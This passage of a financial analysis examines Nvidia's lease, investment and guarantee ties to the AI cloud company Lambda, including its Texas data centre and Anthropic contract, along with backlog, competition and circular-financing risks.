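Nvidia is not publicly known to have guaranteed Anthropic's payments or Lambda's debts, but it appears to have promised to pay for the site itself. In July 2026 Hut 8 disclosed 15-year leases worth $19.6 billion with an unnamed investment-grade tenant. Five people told the Financial Times that the tenant was Nvidia, but Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to *Nvidia behind $50 billion lease on Texas data center, FT reports* (2026). The $50 billion in that title includes options to renew. Nvidia's spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the report, according to 张's *从卖芯片到租机房，英伟达500亿数据中心租约曝光*, a Chinese article on the deal.

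Nvidia's quarterly report lists $20 billion of data-centre leases that the company expects to reassign to third parties. The leases have terms of about 15 years and are due to start between early 2027 and early 2029. The report does not name Hut 8 or Lambda in connection with them, but their length and value are so similar to those of the Texas site's lease that it is probably one of them.

A tenant owes rent directly, unlike a guarantor, who pays only if someone else defaults. If Lambda is subletting from Nvidia, as press accounts suggest, Nvidia would still owe Hut 8 the rent if Lambda or Anthropic stopped paying. Anthropic's contract also ends long before the lease. Even if Anthropic took the whole campus for six years, the lease would still have nine years and about $12 billion of rent left.

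Nvidia's promise has already helped Hut 8 borrow. *500亿美元得州数据中心神秘租户身份揭晓* (钟, 2026) reports that Moody's rated $4.3 billion of Hut 8's project bonds investment grade, and credits Nvidia's backing for the rating. The bonds pay 6.129 per cent.

How Lambda will borrow for the chips is less clear. 张 writes that Anthropic and other AI companies that are rapidly spending cash struggle to get investment-grade credit ratings. Without a company with stronger credit backing the rent, Lambda may not be able to borrow again on the terms of its August loan.

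Nvidia could provide that support. Its quarterly report lists $36 billion of agreements under which AI clouds buy its hardware and Nvidia commits to rent capacity from them. The clouds can withdraw the capacity and sell it to other customers at a better price, which reduces what Nvidia owes. Such an agreement would reassure Lambda's lenders that Nvidia would pay if Anthropic did not. But Nvidia does not name the clouds, and nothing public shows that the Texas project has such an agreement.

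### Anthropic accounts for most of the backlog

Lambda's backlog, the value of signed contracts it has not yet delivered, rose from $15 billion in June 2026 to $50 billion in September. The figures come from an investor letter that The Wall Street Journal saw and 信報 relayed. The $35 billion increase equals the reported value of Anthropic's contract, so the September total almost certainly includes that contract.

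| Customer | Value of contracts | Share of $50 billion backlog |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $35 billion | 70% |
| Nvidia, 2025 rental contracts | Up to $1.5 billion | Up to 3% |
| Microsoft and all others | At least $13.5 billion | At least 27% |

Nvidia's share would be lower if Lambda had already delivered part of the 2025 contracts, and higher if Nvidia had signed new ones. Microsoft's share is unknown because neither company has published the contract's exact value.

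Nvidia therefore matters much less to Lambda as a customer than it did in 2025, but more as a landlord, if the press reports are right. Its own contracts make up about 3 per cent of the backlog, while another 70 per cent reportedly depends on a building that Lambda will rent from Nvidia. Lambda cannot deliver Anthropic's computing power until Hut 8 finishes the building and Nvidia provides access to it.

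### A share sale before a 2027 listing

The larger backlog helped Lambda ask investors for a higher valuation. In August it was in talks to raise up to $3 billion at a valuation of $12 billion or more, according to 金融界. By October the plan had grown to as much as $4 billion at about $14.5 billion, with the investment firms Blackstone and Coatue leading the round, 信報 reported. The October valuation is nearly two and a half times that of November 2025.

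If $14.5 billion is the value before the new money, investors putting in $4 billion would own about 22 per cent of Lambda. Nvidia's percentage would shrink by the same proportion unless it bought more shares. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the round had closed.

信報 describes the round as the last before a stock-market listing, which Lambda's management is aiming for in 2027. Lambda had earlier prepared to list as soon as the first half of 2026. The disclosures required for a listing should make it much easier to measure how much Lambda depends on Nvidia and Anthropic.

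### Other clouds got Vera Rubin first

Lambda will also need Nvidia's newest chips, but it was not among the first clouds named as having them. In July 2026, racks of Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle, according to *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026). The same announcement named Lambda only as an early user of photonics switches. In November, secwatch.observer's summary of Nvidia's results added Nebius, another neocloud, to the clouds receiving the racks, but not Lambda.

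No date is known for Lambda's first Vera Rubin racks. Lambda could have received some without a public announcement, and it may not need many until the Texas site opens. But Google and Microsoft, which design chips that compete with Nvidia's, were on the list in July, so Nvidia's stake in Lambda evidently did not put Lambda ahead of them.

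## What the ties mean for concentration in AI computing power

Nvidia's support for Lambda helps a small company compete with Amazon, Microsoft and Google in cloud rental, but it also strengthens Nvidia's position as the leading chip supplier, because Lambda buys GPUs only from Nvidia.

### Who buys Nvidia's chips

Nvidia's sales figures give a rough idea of how large the neoclouds have become. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, by the investor Tunguz (2026), reports that in the three months to October 2026 hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products and all other customers bought $47.5 billion, or 44 per cent of the total. The second group also includes AI labs, manufacturers and other businesses, so the neoclouds' own share is smaller.

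Neoclouds may account for about a third of Nvidia's data-centre sales. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that neoclouds would have 8 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, up from about 3 a year earlier. She put Nvidia's potential revenue from a gigawatt of Blackwell systems at $25 billion. The 5 added gigawatts would be worth $125 billion, or about 35 per cent of a year's data-centre sales at Nvidia's average pace from February to October. The estimate is crude, since a cloud may buy chips long before it switches them on. The neoclouds' share of all new AI computing power must be lower than their share of Nvidia's sales, because Google and Amazon run large numbers of chips of their own design.

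Nvidia's own share of AI computing power is harder to derive from spending. According to Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel* (2026), the five largest hyperscalers expected to spend roughly $800 billion in 2026. That is an average of $200 billion a quarter, and the $60.1 billion that hyperscalers paid Nvidia is about 30 per cent of that quarterly average. But the $800 billion also pays for land, buildings and power equipment, so Nvidia's share of their spending on chips must be much higher.

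Lambda is small, and it matters to concentration mainly as an example of how Nvidia treats the whole sector. Its 47 megawatts in mid-2025 was less than 2 per cent of what the neoclouds had at the end of that year, and the 350 megawatts it probably owes Anthropic would be about 4 per cent of the 8 gigawatts.

Neoclouds compete with the hyperscalers. In *Nvidia Is Speedrunning the Creation of a Synthetic Hyperscaler*, taekim writes that AI labs began to prefer neoclouds because they were cheaper and less rigid about how they built clusters, and puts their margins at around 20 per cent, half of what the big clouds would accept. But hyperscalers are also among the neoclouds' largest customers. NeuronFeed reports that Microsoft has committed about $60 billion to them. When Microsoft rents Lambda's chips, it decides who uses them, so the contract does little to spread control of computing power.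 Lambda's contract with Anthropic does more, because it gives an AI lab another place to rent computing power.

### What is in the $170 billion

In October 2026 The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* added up the financial support Nvidia had promised its customers. Dina (2026) summarises the count in *Huang* as up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments, plus more than $7 billion that Nvidia had invested or agreed to invest in AI clouds.

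The $164.5 billion matches four items in the quarterly report for July 2026 from Nvidia (2026).

| Nvidia's commitment | Maximum amount | Link to Lambda |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees for OpenAI's campus in Ohio | $105 billion | None |
| Agreements to rent capacity from AI clouds | $36 billion | Unknown, as Nvidia does not name the clouds |
| Data-centre leases that Nvidia expects to pass on | $20 billion | Probably includes the Texas site |
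| Guarantees of AI clouds' own leases | $3.5 billion | Unknown |

The article's title is misleading because nearly two-thirds of the commitments support OpenAI, which is an AI lab, not a neocloud. The other three items total $59.5 billion.

The count leaves out Nvidia's $29 billion of cloud agreements for its own research, which probably include whatever remains of the 2025 rental contracts with Lambda. Nvidia also held $99 billion of shares in other companies and had promised to invest another $25 billion.

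By October the guarantees had risen by $9.5 billion to $118 billion, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). The Ohio campus still accounted for $105 billion, so the other guarantees had grown from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion in three months. Tunguz puts commitments to rent from neoclouds at $32 billion for October, so these may have shrunk as other customers took the capacity.

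Nvidia's 2025 rental contracts with Lambda would be less than 1 per cent of the $164.5 billion. The $19.6 billion Texas lease is about 12 per cent. If Nvidia is the tenant there, that one building accounts for nearly all of Nvidia's exposure to Lambda's business.

### What Nvidia could do with its power over Lambda

Nvidia's greatest power comes from deciding who gets its chips. Kress expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028, so Nvidia will have to keep choosing between buyers. It could delay chips for a cloud that also bought from AMD, or send them early to one that did as Nvidia wished. Nothing public shows that it has threatened Lambda in this way. Press reports say that Nvidia favoured Lambda when allocating H100s in 2023, but Lambda was not on its early lists of clouds running Vera Rubin. Lambda was also loyal to Nvidia before the shortage, because its customers'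 software needed CUDA.

Nvidia can also raise prices. Dina reports that it has told customers AI servers will cost over 15 per cent more because memory is scarce. A hyperscaler can respond by using more of its own chips, but Lambda can only pay the higher price, buy fewer chips or spend years adapting to another supplier.

Nvidia's shares in Lambda give it less influence, because its stake is probably small. The money it invested may matter more. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lenders rarely cover the whole price of a GPU project, and Nvidia's investments help neoclouds pay the rest. Nvidia made such an investment in Lambda in February 2025, alongside many other investors.

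Nvidia has clearly made rental commitments to Lambda, and it can decide which clouds get them. In 2026 it introduced a version that ties it more closely to the clouds. Nvidia guarantees payment for a minimum amount of capacity, typically for six years, and in return takes a share of what the cloud earns from other customers above that minimum. If the minimum is $60 million a year and customers pay the cloud $100 million, Nvidia pays nothing and gets part of the extra $40 million. If they pay only $40 million, Nvidia pays the other $20 million.

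Nvidia's backstop could make computing power easier for small companies to get. Lenders usually want one strong customer to book a whole data centre for years, which shuts out startups. If Nvidia covers the minimum rent, a cloud company can rent to many smaller customers instead. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) says broader access is Nvidia's objective. However, Nvidia would also earn a share of the rent from clouds that compete with each other, and would gain if rents stayed high. Nobody has reported that Lambda has such an agreement.

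Nvidia has asked for exclusivity most openly in its guarantees. In exchange for Nvidia's support, the Ohio campus will host only Nvidia's systems, with limited exceptions. The leases run for 20 years, so a rival with a better chip in 2035 might still be unable to sell it there. No similar term has become public in Texas, and one would change little at first because Lambda plans to install Nvidia chips there anyway.

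Lambda may yet benefit from a guarantee. Kress said in August that Nvidia would provide "selective credit enhancement" for nearly 2 gigawatts of computing power for a second AI lab, which she did not name. If the lab is Anthropic, some of that support could cover the Texas project.

### CoreWeave gets more support than Lambda

CoreWeave is much larger than Lambda and has had more help from Nvidia. CoreWeave's revenue reached $2.6 billion in one quarter of 2026, according to TechSpot, more than four times what Lambda probably earned in all of 2025.

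| | CoreWeave | Lambda |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.6 billion in one quarter of 2026 | Probably $550 million to $600 million in 2025 |
| Nvidia's investment | $2 billion in 2026, after earlier purchases | Undisclosed part of a $480 million round |
| Nvidia's rental commitment | Initially $6.3 billion, for unsold capacity | About $1.5 billion, for 18,000 chips |
| Largest known customer contracts | Meta, $35.2 billion | Anthropic, $35 billion |
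| Vera Rubin racks in July 2026 | Yes | None announced |

Nvidia's $6.3 billion commitment to CoreWeave works like insurance. CoreWeave disclosed in September 2025 that until April 2032 Nvidia must buy any capacity CoreWeave cannot sell to others, so Nvidia pays little if CoreWeave finds customers. Lambda's reported contracts are ordinary rentals, which protect Lambda from a slump in demand only for the 18,000 chips Nvidia rents.

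CoreWeave's advantage is some evidence that Lambda is not Nvidia's favourite. It also means Nvidia's support may concentrate the neocloud business itself in fewer companies, because a company with a large guarantee can borrow more cheaply, build sooner and win the contracts that justify the next guarantee.

### What competition authorities have examined

In a June 2024 opinion on generative AI, France's competition authority expressed concern about the industry's dependence on CUDA and about Nvidia's investments in specialist clouds such as CoreWeave. The opinion was a market study and did not find that Nvidia had broken the law.

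In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that the US Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia made it harder to switch suppliers and penalised buyers who also used other companies' chips. Nvidia said it had not received a subpoena. No public information links the investigation to Lambda.

In the litigation note of its report for July 2026, Nvidia acknowledges "regulatory and government inquiries and investigations" without naming any, and says it does not expect them to do material harm. A regulator would have something more specific to examine in a deal that exchanges exclusivity for a guarantee, as in Ohio, than in a minority stake in a customer.

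### Google, Amazon and AMD

Nvidia's rivals put pressure on it mainly through customers much larger than Lambda. If Nvidia charges too much, a hyperscaler can move some of its work to its own chips, such as Google's TPUs. AMD also sells GPUs to anyone.

So far this has slowed Nvidia very little. Its sales to hyperscalers grew by 71 per cent in the year to October 2026, according to Tunguz. Amazon has its own chips but agreed in August to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028. Demand is growing fast enough for both Nvidia and its rivals to expand.

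Tunguz argues that neoclouds are Nvidia's best defence if that changes, because they have no chips of their own to switch to. This is the main reason to think support for Lambda strengthens Nvidia's position. When a large customer rents from Lambda instead of Google, it uses Nvidia chips rather than TPUs. However, Lambda cannot force its customers to stay with Nvidia, and an AI lab whose software runs on several kinds of chip can take its next contract elsewhere.

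Nvidia's rivals have copied its methods. Google has guaranteed rent for data centres that buy its TPUs to serve Anthropic, Dina reports. In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million of its shares for almost nothing, in stages, as part of a deal to supply 6 gigawatts of GPUs. This competition could weaken Nvidia's hold on the chip market, but it also means that a new chipmaker may need both a good chip and a lot of money to lend its customers.

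### Is the demand real?

Critics of circular financing argue that it makes demand look stronger than it is. A supplier that funds its customers reports higher sales, its share price rises, and it has more money to fund the next customer. Lenders see a growing market and lend more. If the final users never pay enough to cover the cost, everyone in the chain loses money at the same time.

The Texas project shows why these ties cause concern. Nvidia owns part of both Lambda and Anthropic, supplies the chips and reportedly leases the building. Each contract may be sensible, but an investor who sees four companies supporting the project could miss how much it depends on Nvidia and Anthropic.

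The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned in June 2026 that a collapse in AI investment could disrupt credit markets on the scale of 2008, according to Dina. It singled out chipmakers that buy shares in companies committed to buying their chips. It called the terms of such deals "typically poorly disclosed" and warned that borrowers might pledge the same asset to several lenders. Lambda's August loan reduces the risk of duplicate pledges by putting the servers in a separate company, but outsiders still cannot check the contract behind the loan.

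*Is There Any Real Money In Renting Out AI GPUs?*, a sceptical analysis from Where's Your Ed At, goes further, arguing that Lambda, CoreWeave and Nebius have no real revenue beyond a few technology giants, OpenAI and Nvidia, and are borrowing for demand that will never arrive. The claim about revenue fits Lambda fairly well, since Amazon and Microsoft provided nearly half of its cloud revenue in mid-2025. Depending on them is risky for Lambda, but they are real customers with plenty of cash, so the dependence does not make the demand circular.

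Nvidia defends the ties by saying that outsiders still decide whether to lend. "We're not making loans," Kress said in August. She argued that AI labs have more customers than they can serve, and that Nvidia can move its chips to another user if one fails. In November, when she was also interim chief executive after Jensen Huang's departure, she said the Ohio guarantee would apply only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment were under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

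There is good evidence of demand from companies that Nvidia does not support. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* cites high GPU rents as a sign that AI labs are still short of computing power. Nvidia's support for its customers would not by itself raise rents, because the extra chips add to supply. Lambda has also signed up Hudson River Trading, a trading firm with no obvious reason to inflate Nvidia's sales.

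Still, some of this outside demand depends on investors' willingness to wait for profits. Kress said that venture capitalists put more than $400 billion into AI in the first half of 2026 and that about 70 per cent of such funding goes on computing, which comes to about $280 billion. She also expected AI labs that need Nvidia's financial backing to provide roughly a quarter of its business in the next financial year. The critics are therefore right that Nvidia is paying to support a large part of its future sales, though most of its customers do not need the help.

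Investors became more doubtful in October. Shares in the neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell by 15 to 20 per cent in a week, and the yield on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15 per cent, Parekh reports. Firmus, an Australian AI cloud, cancelled a stock-market listing after struggling to attract global investors, and Nvidia was soon in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in the company. The charge of circular financing is hard to dismiss when a supplier steps in just after outside investors have refused.

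### What would happen if GPU rents fell

If rents fell, Lambda would first lose income on chips without long contracts. If the rent for an H100 halved from $2.49 an hour, Lambda would need 42 months instead of 21 to recover the chip's price, and newer chips would probably have pushed the rent down again by then.

Long contracts would delay the damage to Lambda if chip rents fell. Suppose the market rent for the chips in Nvidia's $1.3 billion contract fell from $3.71 to $2 an hour. Lambda would still collect the full amount, and Nvidia would pay about $600 million more over four years than the same capacity would cost elsewhere. Anthropic would also have to keep paying the agreed price, but it would have a strong reason to renegotiate, and Lambda would find it hard to refuse talks because Anthropic accounts for most of its backlog.

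Lambda's lenders would fare very differently depending on what secures their loans. *AI Compute Infrastructure* (2026), by the credit-rating agency KBRA, distinguishes between loans that rely on a project's income, on the hardware's resale value and on a customer's promise to pay. The 2024 loan relied on rent from on-demand users, so any lenders still owed money would suffer quickly. Lenders on the $926 million loan should be safe as long as the one strong customer behind it keeps paying. The debt for Microsoft's chips is short-term, so Lambda may have to refinance it when lenders are more cautious, even if Microsoft never misses a payment.

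A general fall in rents for AI computing power would hurt Nvidia in several ways at once. Cloud companies would have no better offers for the capacity Nvidia promised to rent, so Nvidia would have to pay for it. Nvidia's argument that it can move chips to another user works if one customer fails, but it is much weaker if rents are falling everywhere.

Even so, the rental commitments would not ruin Nvidia. Payments under its AI cloud agreements peak at $8 billion a year, while Nvidia made a profit of $65.3 billion in the three months to October 2026. The Ohio guarantees start in stages and shrink as OpenAI pays its rent. Lost chip sales would cost Nvidia far more, since a quarter of the business it forecasts for next year is worth around $180 billion.

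The amount at risk outside Nvidia could grow quickly. In August, Nvidia signed preliminary agreements with six financial firms, including Apollo and Blackstone, to raise more than $500 billion over time. Separate vehicles would borrow to buy the chips, much as Lambda's special-purpose company does. Most of the money would come from insurers and retirement savings, according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia may also promise to cover part of any fall in the hardware's value, which would increase its losses in a slump.

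A slump would probably leave cloud rental more concentrated. Hyperscalers can pay for idle chips out of their other profits, while a neocloud with debts due cannot do so for long. Nvidia could rescue some neoclouds and let others fail, which would give it more power over the survivors. Kress has said Nvidia will be selective, and according to Tunguz she wants clouds to bring their own capital and buildings with power. Lambda reportedly relies on Nvidia for the building in Texas, and still has to raise most of the money for the chips.
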